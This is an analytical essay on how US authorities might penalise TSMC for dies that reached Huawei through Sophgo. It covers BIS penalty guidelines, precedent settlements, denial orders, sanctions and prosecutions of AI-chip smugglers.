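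In November 2023 BIS added a red flag for foundries. It applies when a foundry knows that it is making a chip for a company based in China and that the finished product will have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the density of the manufacturing process, though this often gives too high a figure. If the result is close to 50 billion, the foundry can use standard software to count the transistors in the layout file.

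The Huawei die would have more than 50 billion transistors if it averaged more than about 75 million per square millimetre. Common estimates for TSMC's 7-nanometre process are about 91 million for its densest circuits and 65 million for faster ones. At those densities the die would have roughly 61 billion or 43 billion transistors, so TSMC would have had to check the layout file to be sure. That file would probably also have shown that the die was designed to use high-bandwidth memory, which requires a wide and distinctive connection along the die's edge.

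Chinese companies could lawfully order AI chips below the limits, so Lennart Heim's argument that TSMC should not have made this AI design for any company based in China is too broad as a statement of the law. His worry that Huawei might get such chips is a reason to investigate an order, but it doesn't make the order illegal. His argument is much stronger if the layout suggested that this chip was above the limits. TechSpot accepts that TSMC could not have known about Huawei but argues that TSMC should have been suspicious when such an expensive AI design came from a small company known mainly for its links to Bitmain.

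In TSMC's defence, a foundry sees a layout file and a customer's declaration, and either can mislead it. A transistor count, for example, doesn't reveal the clock speed. BIS wrote in 2023, about its supercomputer controls, that it expected companies to evaluate information they received in the normal course of business, not to get a statement from every computer user in China.

That defence works better against the Huawei theory than against the AI-chip theory, because a layout file shows much more about the chip than about its final customer. TSMC may have asked Sophgo about the design and order sizes and received convincing lies, but if it didn't ask, it would struggle to explain why.

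### Three kinds of foundry

Three hypothetical foundries each ship the same die to the same Chinese intermediary after November 2023. The first asks for performance calculations, checks them against the layout and questions the size of the order, but is deceived by forged answers. The second notices that the order doesn't fit the customer's business but ships it without asking. The third knows the dies are for Huawei. The table assumes that the die exceeds the limits and that nobody has a licence.

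| Foundry | Huawei theory | AI-chip theory | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived despite checks | No violation of the Huawei rule | Civil violation | No |
| Ignored red flags | Violation if BIS can show awareness of a high probability | Civil violation | Only with proof of wilfulness |
| Knew | Violation | Civil violation | Yes, if it knew the shipments were unlawful |

All three have committed a civil violation on the AI-chip theory, which may seem unfair to the one that did its checks. The usual justification for strict liability is that the government would otherwise have to prove a company's state of mind from records the company controls. BIS can still consider the foundry's good faith when deciding whether to bring a case and how large a penalty to seek.

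No published evidence shows that TSMC knew about the diversion. To decide which of the other two cases applies, BIS would need Sophgo's declarations, TSMC's customer reviews and any messages in which TSMC staff questioned the orders. If the estimate of the die's performance is right, TSMC probably committed a civil violation by shipping the dies after 17 November 2023, even if Sophgo deceived it.

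### How long BIS has to act

ECRA has no time limit of its own, so the general federal limits apply, which are five years for both civil penalties and crimes. In April 2024 Congress extended the period for most sanctions violations to ten years, but JD Supra notes that this did not affect ECRA.

The five-year limitations period runs from the date of each shipment, not the date of the order. If TSMC shipped dies in January 2023, BIS has until January 2028 to act on them. For the last shipments, in October 2024, it has until October 2029. Time would therefore run out first on the earlier shipments, for which the AI-chip theory is also weakest. A company can agree to pause the limitations period, and BIS can ask for this when a company that has reported itself wants more time to complete its account. It is not public whether TSMC has signed such an agreement.

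David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the statute of limitations to ten years, according to Mondaq. A House committee approved a bill to extend it by 44 votes to 0 in April, and The Lobby's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026) lists the bill as still awaiting a vote of the full House. Senators Husted and Warner introduced a Senate version in August. Under that bill, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), BIS meets the deadline by issuing a charging letter, the document that formally accuses a company.

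The Senate bill does not say whether the longer limit would apply to past violations. Courts have generally been more willing to let Congress extend a period that is still running than to revive one that has expired. If the bill becomes law before January 2028 and courts apply it to the Sophgo shipments, BIS would have until 2033 and 2034 to bring a case.

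## Setting the foundry's penalty

As of early December 2026, BIS has not announced a charge against TSMC, a settlement with it or a decision to close the case. The only figure for a possible fine comes from Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the matter in April 2025. TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle, according to the report, which the South China Morning Post carried as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear at the time how or when the case would end. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar still called the fine "potential".

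In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen people charged in six investigations of chip smuggling but did not mention TSMC. The omission proves little, because BIS settles many of its cases in private and publishes them only when they are over.

### From proposed charging letter to final order

BIS usually begins a civil case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which is a draft of its accusations. The company can respond with evidence and legal arguments, and the two sides negotiate. Under BIS's *Part 766*, the part of the EAR on enforcement procedure, a settlement at this stage needs only the approval of the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, currently David Peters, and no judge takes part. The German engineering company Bosch settled this way in June 2026, after BIS alleged 109 violations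 in a proposed charging letter, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026).

If the talks fail, the case goes through these steps:

1. BIS issues a formal charging letter and files it with an administrative law judge, which stops the limitations clock.
2. The company has 30 days to answer. Any allegation it doesn't deny counts as admitted, and if it doesn't answer at all, the judge accepts BIS's version of the facts.
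3. Either side can ask for a hearing, normally in Washington. The judge can admit evidence that an ordinary court would exclude.
4. The judge recommends a decision to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The Under Secretary has 30 days to confirm it, change it or throw it out.
5. The company can then take the final decision to a federal district court, where the law allows it.

The whole administrative case should take no more than a year, though the judge can extend it. TSMC might not welcome step 4. The current Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, called reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025, according to Claims Journal (2025).

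Since June 2022, BIS has made charging letters public when it files them, but it releases other case documents only when a case ends. BIS has therefore probably not formally charged TSMC. But it could have sent a proposed charging letter months ago without anyone outside the talks knowing.

Both sides have good reasons to settle. BIS normally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction if a company settles early, but it can add charges if the company fights, and its penalties are usually higher once litigation has begun. In litigation, BIS would have to hand over documents and prove its case on a question judges have rarely considered, namely how much a foundry must know about a chip before the foreign direct product rule applies. If BIS lost on that question, other foundries could use the same defence.

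### The legal maximum

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is listed in eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* and normally rises every year. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the government from collecting the price data needed to adjust them.

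The fixed sum matters mainly for small shipments, since twice the shipment's value is greater once that value exceeds about $187,000. The SemiAnalysis estimates imply a price of roughly $172 a die, so a shipment of about 1,100 dies, or 14 wafers, would reach that value. Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25, so the limit for most of TSMC's shipments to Sophgo is probably twice their value.

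SemiAnalysis put the value of those orders at about $500 million, and twice that is $1 billion. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) attributes the reported fine to the same rule. The $1 billion therefore looks like the most that BIS could ask for in an ordinary settlement, rather than a forecast of what it will ask for. The SemiAnalysis estimate may not be independent of the reported fine, because SemiAnalysis published it a little after the Reuters report.

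The true maximum could be lower. BIS measures a transaction by documents such as invoices, so the maximum depends on the price Sophgo paid for the dies, which is far less than the value of Huawei's finished processors. BIS can also count only the shipments it charges as violations. Its case is strongest for those after 17 November 2023, when the rules on AI chips changed. If TSMC shipped the dies at a steady rate from January 2023 to October 2024, about half of the shipments came after that date, and the maximum penalty for them would be about $500 million.

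The penalty could also be higher. If the case went to a judge, BIS could charge two violations for one shipment, for example making an unlicensed export and acting with knowledge of a violation, each with its own maximum. Doing so would require much stronger evidence about what TSMC knew than anyone has published.

The maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). Companies can pay much more than that, because another federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime, and courts can also order a company to forfeit the proceeds.

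BIS wants higher civil limits. Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee in February that the current limits "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A House bill would raise them to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. A committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025), and Senators Kennedy and Kim have introduced a matching bill. The new maximum on orders worth $500 million would be $2 billion. The higher limits would apply only to violations committed after the bill became law, so they could not affect the Sophgo shipments.

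### How BIS works out a penalty

BIS's penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, explain how it chooses a figure below the maximum. BIS starts with a base amount that depends on whether the company reported the violation itself (a "voluntary self-disclosure") and whether the case was "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The last column of the table assumes that BIS charges all $500 million of the Sophgo orders.

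| Type of case | Highest base amount | On orders of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Half the transaction value | $250 million |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | The transaction value | $500 million |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Half the legal maximum | $500 million |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | The legal maximum | $1 billion |

BIS can choose a base amount below these ceilings. It then raises that amount for aggravating factors and lowers it for mitigating ones, but never exceeds the legal maximum. The guidelines assign no percentages to the factors, so two careful officials could reach penalties hundreds of millions of dollars apart on the same facts.

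It is unclear whether TSMC would get credit for self-disclosure. TSMC alerted the Commerce Department in October 2024, around the time it learned where the dies had gone. To qualify, a company must generally report before the government has learned of the matter from someone else and begun an inquiry, and must follow up with a full account. TechInsights made the discovery and may have spoken to American officials as well as to TSMC. If TSMC reported first, the credit could halve its base amount. Even without the credit, its prompt report would count in its favour as part of its response.

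Whether the case is egregious depends mostly on how wilful or reckless the company was, how much its managers knew or should have known, and how much the violation harmed the purposes of the controls. Of these, harm counts most against TSMC. Huawei may have received nearly 3 million AI dies, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any licence application from TSMC, and the rule's purpose was to slow China's progress in AI.

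Judging whether TSMC acted knowingly or recklessly requires documents that are not public. The guidelines direct BIS to consider warning signs and to ask what "reasonable due diligence" would have revealed. If TSMC's staff checked Sophgo's declared performance against the layout and Sophgo fooled them with false answers, I expect BIS to treat the case as non-egregious despite the harm. If they noticed that the dies were too large and too many for such a customer and shipped them anyway, the case looks reckless.

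The other factors are mixed. TSMC is one of the most experienced exporters in the world, so it can't plead ignorance of the rules. But the Sophgo orders made up only about 0.3 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 2024, which makes it easier to believe that senior managers never looked at them. TSMC also stopped the shipments and reviewed its other customers, both of which are mitigating factors under the guidelines. It could earn further credit by agreeing to pause the limitations period or by giving BIS evidence against Sophgo and other intermediaries. That evidence may be more useful to BIS than a somewhat larger fine, since Sophgo's records are in China.

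### What other companies have paid

The guidelines give BIS so much discretion that its past settlements are a better indication of the likely penalty. The table's ratio is the penalty as a share of the sales. The entries for GlobalFoundries and ZTE, and the details of Seagate's and Cadence's conduct, come from US government announcements at the time.

| Company and year | Sales | Penalty | Ratio | Self-disclosed? | Conduct |
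|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017) | At least $32 million of US goods | $1.19 billion to three agencies | Not comparable | No | Supplied Iran, lied to investigators, pleaded guilty |
| Seagate (2023) | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% | No | Sold hard drives to Huawei after rivals had stopped |
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | $17.1 million | $500,000 | About 3% | Yes | Sent wafers to a listed packaging firm after a data-entry error |
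| Cadence (2025) | Perhaps $45 million | $95 million to BIS | About 200% | No | Sold design tools to a listed military university under an alias, pleaded guilty |
| Exyte (January 2026) | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | About 54% | Yes | Caused transfers to SMIC's plants |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | None reported | Sent machines to SMIC through South Korea |
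| Bosch (June 2026) | About $72 million | $36.2 million | About 50% | Yes | Sold foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei |

Cadence's sales figure is a guess based on the $45 million it forfeited in the criminal case, since forfeiture is meant to take away what a company earned from the crime. ZTE has no useful ratio because its total covers criminal fines and the claims of several agencies.

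Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty the law allows, and the reasons are fairly clear. BIS had told the company in a September 2020 letter that it needed a licence for certain sales to SMIC. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, BIS then cited internal messages in which staff worried about delays, being refused a licence and losing SMIC to competitors. BIS (2026) reported that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company.

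Bosch's case is legally closer to TSMC's, because BIS reached Bosch's products through a foreign direct product rule. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination* describes how two Bosch subsidiaries outside the United States sold Huawei sensors and software that were also made outside the United States. Bosch reported itself and added 66 people to its compliance staff. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up $11.4 million, but Bosch paid only about $3.6 million of this, which BIS deducted from its own penalty. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) puts the sales at about $72 million. The $36 million penalty was almost exactly half of that, which is the highest base penalty for a non-egregious case that a company has disclosed. The match is striking, but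 BIS may have arrived at the figure in some other way.

Exyte's penalty was slightly more than half the value of its unlicensed sales to SMIC, even though the company reported itself and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC*, had not realised that the goods needed a licence.

GlobalFoundries, an American company, is the only other foundry in the table, and its case is the most encouraging one for TSMC. GlobalFoundries made wafers for a chip designer and sent them to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging firm linked to SMIC and on the Entity List. It had not entered the packaging firm in the right place in its records, so its screening system missed 74 shipments. BIS accepted that this was a mistake and fined the company about 3 percent of the shipments' value.

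Seagate's ratio is low for a company that didn't disclose, partly because the sales were so large. BIS said at the time that the $300 million penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales. Seagate had read the Huawei rule as not covering its drives, while its two main rivals had stopped selling to Huawei.

These cases are of limited use for two reasons. First, BIS changed its guidelines in September 2024 to remove the cap of $250,000 per violation on the base amount in non-egregious cases (BIS 2024), so Seagate's ratio may be a poor guide to what BIS would ask for now. Second, BIS has become much more severe. Its civil penalties rose from about $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. By July 2026 they had doubled again, according to Kessler's testimony to Congress,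 reported in Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Most of the 2026 total comes from Applied Materials.

The second, more basic limit is that none of these companies had a customer who concealed the real buyer, as Sophgo appears to have done to TSMC. Even GlobalFoundries had the recipient's name in its shipping records.

### What the ratios would mean for TSMC

Applied to orders of $500 million, the ratios give very different sums.

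| Precedent | Penalty on $500 million |
|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | About $15 million |
| Seagate | About $135 million |
| Bosch | About $250 million |
| Exyte | About $270 million |
| Applied Materials | $1 billion |

TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion. Even the largest of these fines, $1 billion, would be only about 1.1 percent of that, or roughly four days' revenue. It would be a smaller share now, because TSMC has grown a lot since.

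The profit on the orders is a more useful comparison, because a company that keeps part of that profit has still gained from the violation. TSMC kept about 40 percent of its revenue as net profit in 2024. If the Sophgo orders were as profitable as its business overall, TSMC made about $200 million on them. They may have been less profitable, because 7-nanometre production is several years old and some of those factories had spare capacity in 2023. But filling spare capacity adds little cost, so the orders could have increased TSMC's profit by more than $200 million.

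If TSMC made $200 million in profit on the dies, a fine at Seagate's ratio would leave it with about $65 million. A fine at Bosch's ratio would take all of the profit and about $50 million more, and the maximum fine would be five times the profit. BIS could therefore justify a fine of about $250 million without showing recklessness, on the ground that TSMC shouldn't profit from selling dies it had no licence to sell. A fine at GlobalFoundries' ratio would be hard to defend, because a $15 million penalty would leave TSMC with more than nine-tenths of its profit and the harm was far greater than in GlobalFoundries' case.

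The case for the full $1 billion penalty is weaker than headlines suggest. A penalty that size would require BIS to charge every shipment, treat the case as egregious, give no credit for disclosure, and find no reason in TSMC's later conduct to reduce the amount. BIS did all of this, or something like it, to Applied Materials, but in that case it had a prior warning letter and damaging internal messages. Nobody has published similar evidence about TSMC.

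If BIS charges all the shipments and the published facts are roughly right, I guess the fine would be between $135 million and $500 million. The lower half of that range fits a foundry that asked sensible questions and got false answers. If BIS charges only the shipments after November 2023, the range falls by about half. Evidence that managers ignored warnings from staff would push the fine well above the range.

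Politics could also change the size of the fine. In early 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in fines, and BIS can use a large total to show that it has kept that promise. A $500 million fine would be larger than any that BIS counts as a stand-alone penalty. (BIS leaves ZTE out of that ranking, presumably because of the criminal case.) But Taiwan would probably object, and the US government wants TSMC to keep building factories in Arizona.

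### Responses other than a fine

Instead of imposing a fine, BIS can close a case without action if the evidence is insufficient or the conduct doesn't deserve a response. It can also send a warning letter, which is how it usually handles small or careless mistakes. In fiscal year 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions.

A warning letter to TSMC would make sense if the investigation failed to establish the die's performance or showed that a convincing fraud had deceived TSMC despite its care. But the guidelines reserve warnings for cases that don't warrant a civil penalty, and a letter would seem inconsistent with the fine Bosch paid for selling sensors to Huawei. A warning would at least end the uncertainty for TSMC's customers and investors, who don't yet know whether a penalty is coming.

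BIS can also settle without a monetary penalty by imposing conditions such as training, backed by a suspended denial order that takes effect only if the company breaks them. BIS offers this option for violations that are not egregious and have caused no serious harm to national security. TSMC might be able to show that its violations were not egregious, but it would have trouble showing that they caused no serious harm.

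BIS can also attach conditions to a fine, and for a company as rich as TSMC these may matter more than the fine itself. Applied Materials had to carry out two internal audits of its China business, report the results to BIS and accept a three-year suspended denial order, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). BIS can instead require an audit by an outside expert, which would be more useful in TSMC's case because the main open question is whether its own reviewers missed things. SemiAnalysis suspects that Huawei used other shell companies to order chips from TSMC, and an outside auditor who compared past orders with known Huawei products might find them.

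A monitor goes further than an auditor, working inside the company for several years, seeing new transactions as they happen and reporting to the government. This would be difficult at a foundry, which holds the secret designs of competing companies. Nvidia and AMD, for example, would both want to know who could open their layout files. BIS could limit the monitor to orders from Chinese-headquartered customers and from new companies without a track record, where the risk of diversion is highest.

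TSMC would probably resist admitting a violation more than paying a penalty. Exyte's affiliate admitted its conduct when it settled. An admission establishes the facts, which helps other foundries see what went wrong, but shareholders could use it in a lawsuit and prosecutors could use it in a criminal case. BIS has no power to settle criminal cases, so TSMC would want the Justice Department to close any inquiry at the same time. Applied Materials got that result when the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission both ended their investigations without action.

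### What a denial order would do

An active denial order is the most severe measure BIS can take against a company, because it also stops other companies from supplying that company with items subject to the EAR.

When ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, settled in 2017, it accepted a seven-year suspended denial order and told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved. In fact it had paid most of them their full bonuses. BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. ZTE's phones and network equipment depended on American chips and software, and on 9 May the company announced that its main operations had ceased.

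President Trump then intervened. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and to put $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace its board and senior managers and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the order in July. ZTE had paid the 2017 fine and carried on, but it came close to collapse after less than a month without American supplies.

A full denial order on TSMC would work even faster in some ways. Its factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three American companies whose engineers and spare parts keep the production lines running. TSMC could operate for a while on its stocks of parts, but output would fall as machines broke down. The order would disrupt new designs sooner, because Nvidia exports American technology when it sends TSMC the layout of a new chip, and it could not lawfully do that while TSMC was under the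 order. TSMC also could not ship finished dies that were subject to the EAR, as Nvidia's AI chips are.

The United States would suffer badly because American AI companies would lose their supply of new chips. Huawei would still keep the dies it already has. By common estimates, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's AI chips, Apple's phone processors and most of AMD's products. Those companies could not send the same design files to Samsung or Intel, because engineers have to redesign a chip for each foundry's process. That usually takes more than a year, and neither rival has enough spare capacity.

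For that reason, BIS is very unlikely to impose a full denial order on TSMC. The same problem makes a suspended order a weaker threat. ZTE had to take the threat seriously because BIS could carry it out with little harm to most Americans, whereas TSMC's lawyers know that the harm from cutting off TSMC would make BIS very reluctant to act.

BIS can also issue a temporary denial order without a hearing, but only to prevent an imminent violation. It would have to show that TSMC was about to break the rules or was likely to do so again. That would be difficult because TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024 and has since cut off another suspicious customer.

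A narrower order is more realistic. The guidelines let BIS limit a denial to particular items, destinations or customers. For example, it could bar TSMC for three years from making chips at 16 nanometres or below for any company headquartered in China, and suspend the order as long as TSMC passed its audits. This would leave supplies to American companies alone. Chinese customers provided about 11 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and only part of that came from advanced chips. TSMC has already halted some of this business because BIS tightened its rules for foundries, so it would lose less from the order now than it would have before. But BIS could actually carry out the threat, and three years of lost sales could cost TSMC more than a fine of $250 million.

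## Choosing measures against the buyers

Most of the dies had probably left Taiwan by the time TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, and American agencies cannot seize them in China. Measures against the buyers can still cut off further supplies, take money and goods that a court can reach, or put people in prison.

| Measure | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of US departments | Reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy |
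| Denial order | BIS | A violation, certain criminal convictions or, for a temporary order, an imminent violation |
| Blocking sanctions | US Treasury | That the company fits a sanctions programme |
| US prosecution | Justice Department | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Prosecution abroad | The intermediary's own country | A crime under that country's law |

### Listing Sophgo

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List on 16 January 2025, three months after the discovery. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Half use the name Sophgo or Sophon. BIS does not say that the others belong to the same group. They include PowerAIR, the Singapore company that TSMC had reportedly cut off separately.

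The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three reasons for listing the companies. It said that they help develop advanced chips that China can use for weapons and surveillance, supply Chinese public security bodies, and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not accuse Sophgo of having passed TSMC's dies to Huawei, and did not need to, because the committee can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is a significant risk. In its press release, BIS also described Sophgo as "acting at the behest of Beijing", a claim it left out of the legal notice.

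Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the 16 companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. BIS also applied a foreign direct product rule to them, so the requirement covers even ordinary chips that a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea makes for them with American machines. The committee adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep Sophgo on the list.

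Sophgo is a private company and does not publish its finances, so it is hard to tell how it has fared since. It had already lost TSMC as a supplier, and the listing also cut off its lawful access to other foreign foundries and to new American design software. It may still be able to use Chinese foundries such as SMIC, because BIS has little power to stop one listed Chinese company from supplying another. No US agency has announced a fine or criminal charges against Sophgo.

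### Denial orders

A listing is a precaution, whereas a denial order usually punishes a violation. If BIS sent Sophgo a charging letter and Sophgo ignored it, BIS would win by default, without needing any records from China. BIS would have trouble collecting a fine, but a denial order would work without Sophgo's cooperation because Sophgo's suppliers have to obey it.

A denial order would add little against a company already on the Entity List under a presumption of denial. It is more useful against an intermediary that BIS has not listed, or one that keeps changing its name. BIS can extend the order to people and companies connected with the original target by ownership, control or business ties, if necessary to prevent evasion. It can therefore name the person who runs a series of shell companies. But BIS has to identify that person first, and the order does not stop a supplier who is willing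 to break the law.

### What Huawei still has to lose

Another listing would do almost nothing to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019 and subject to its own foreign direct product rule since 2020. For some years BIS let some American companies keep selling Huawei less advanced chips, but in 2024 it revoked licences that Intel and Qualcomm had been using. The TSMC dies reached Huawei while all the main restrictions were in force.

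The Justice Department has had more success against Huawei in an unrelated case. On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the company and three subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sentencing is set for 14 September 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Why Was China's Tech Giant Huawei Convicted Of Fraud And Money Laundering* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026), the penalties could run to billions of dollars, and Huawei will appeal.

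The case shows that American prosecutors can convict a Chinese company of this size, but the verdict came nearly eight years after they announced the first charges in early 2019. A case over the TSMC dies could take as long, and prosecutors would have to prove that Huawei wilfully took part in the diversion. A $2 billion fine might not hurt Huawei much either, since it would be less than 2 percent of the company's 2024 sales of about $118 billion.

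The verdict may also let BIS issue a denial order against Huawei without proving anything about Sophgo. ECRA allows BIS to deny export privileges for up to ten years to anyone convicted of certain crimes, including violations of the main US sanctions law. The order would remove any remaining chance of licences, but Huawei already gets few, so the effect would be small.

Huawei is more vulnerable through its customers. Under the EAR, nobody may buy, use or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without a licence could break this rule, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips through a violation. The warning could limit Huawei's exports, because a Malaysian or Saudi operator that also wants Nvidia chips can't ignore it. It does nothing about the dies in China, where data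 centres can largely ignore it.

### What blocking sanctions would add

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose blocking sanctions on a company by adding it to the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs. Americans may not do business with a listed company and must freeze any of its property they hold. Foreign banks usually drop an SDN too, because most dollar payments pass through American banks and the Treasury can punish foreigners who help a sanctioned company. The sanctions automatically cover any company that SDNs own at least half of.

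The Treasury can sanction a company without proving a crime, but it has to fit the company into an existing programme, such as the one on weapons proliferation, or wait for the president to create a new one. A chip reseller whose only known offence is smuggling servers might not fit easily into any existing programme.

For a small intermediary outside China, blocking could be worse than an Entity List entry. A reseller in Singapore that can't buy from Nvidia can still sell other products, but one that can't keep a bank account will probably close. If the Treasury also names the owner, that person can't simply open another company and bank account. Resellers can get around blocking by using nominees, or by taking payment in yuan through a bank with no American business. China's Bank of Kunlun kept handling payments for Iran after the Treasury cut it off from the American financial system in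 2012.

Blocking Huawei would be a far bigger step. Huawei is on a Treasury list that only bars Americans from investing in its securities, which has little effect because its shares aren't publicly traded. Full blocking would threaten its business outside China, which brought in more than a quarter of its revenue in 2024. Phone companies in dozens of countries use Huawei equipment, and many would have trouble paying for repairs and spare parts.

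American companies would lose money too. According to The Korea Times, Huawei's lawyer told the Brooklyn court that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licensing fees, 75 percent of it to US companies. Blocking Huawei would stop such payments unless the Treasury made an exception. The Treasury might also have to back down, as it has before. In September 2019 it sanctioned two tanker companies of the Chinese shipping group COSCO for carrying Iranian oil. Freight rates soared, and four months later it lifted the sanctions on one of the companies.

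I think blocking sanctions are better suited to resellers and their owners than to Huawei. Against Huawei, they are mainly useful as a threat, and that threat is weak while Washington is trying to preserve a trade truce with Beijing.

### Prosecuting the resellers

The Commerce and Justice departments did not name the six smuggling investigations behind their count of 17 defendants. Six published cases have 17 defendants in total, including one company, so they are probably the ones the departments meant.

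| Case | Defendants | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| California company formed 20 days after the licence requirement began | 2 people | Shipped chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 4 people | Exported Nvidia chips to China |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | 3 people and 1 company | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips |
| Super Micro servers, New York | 3 people | Diverted servers to China through a company that bought $2.5 billion worth |
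| Thailand route | 3 people | Sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for China |
| Earthmade Computer, California | 1 person | Smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers |

The largest case involves servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations, made public in March 2026. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The three allegedly told a company in Southeast Asia to order servers and claim to be the final user, and a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

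The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a specific figure for diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, though headlines often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

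The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as the trial date. Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. If the allegations are true, two insiders at the seller were working for the buyers, and no questionnaire sent to the customer would have exposed them.

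The Earthmade case is similar but smaller. Federal agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment describes an order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. Emails like that can prove wilfulness, and BIS would struggle to find such evidence in a foundry's files.

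The remaining cases are smaller or less advanced. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced the Florida charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

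None of the 17 defendants is the Chinese company or agency that was supposed to receive the chips. Prosecutors can arrest the people who buy, relabel and ship chips in the United States, but China does not extradite its own citizens. The threat of prison may deter an American businessman and gives someone like Sun a reason to identify others, but a customer in China can look for another supplier.

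But forfeiture can reach that customer's money if the customer has paid in advance. In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, traces more than $50 million of their funding to wire transfers from China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports prosecutors' estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The US Attorney said agents had stopped roughly $100 million more from leaving, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). If those figures are right, agents stopped about two-thirds of the shipments by value, an unusually good result that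 depended on finding the scheme while it was still running.

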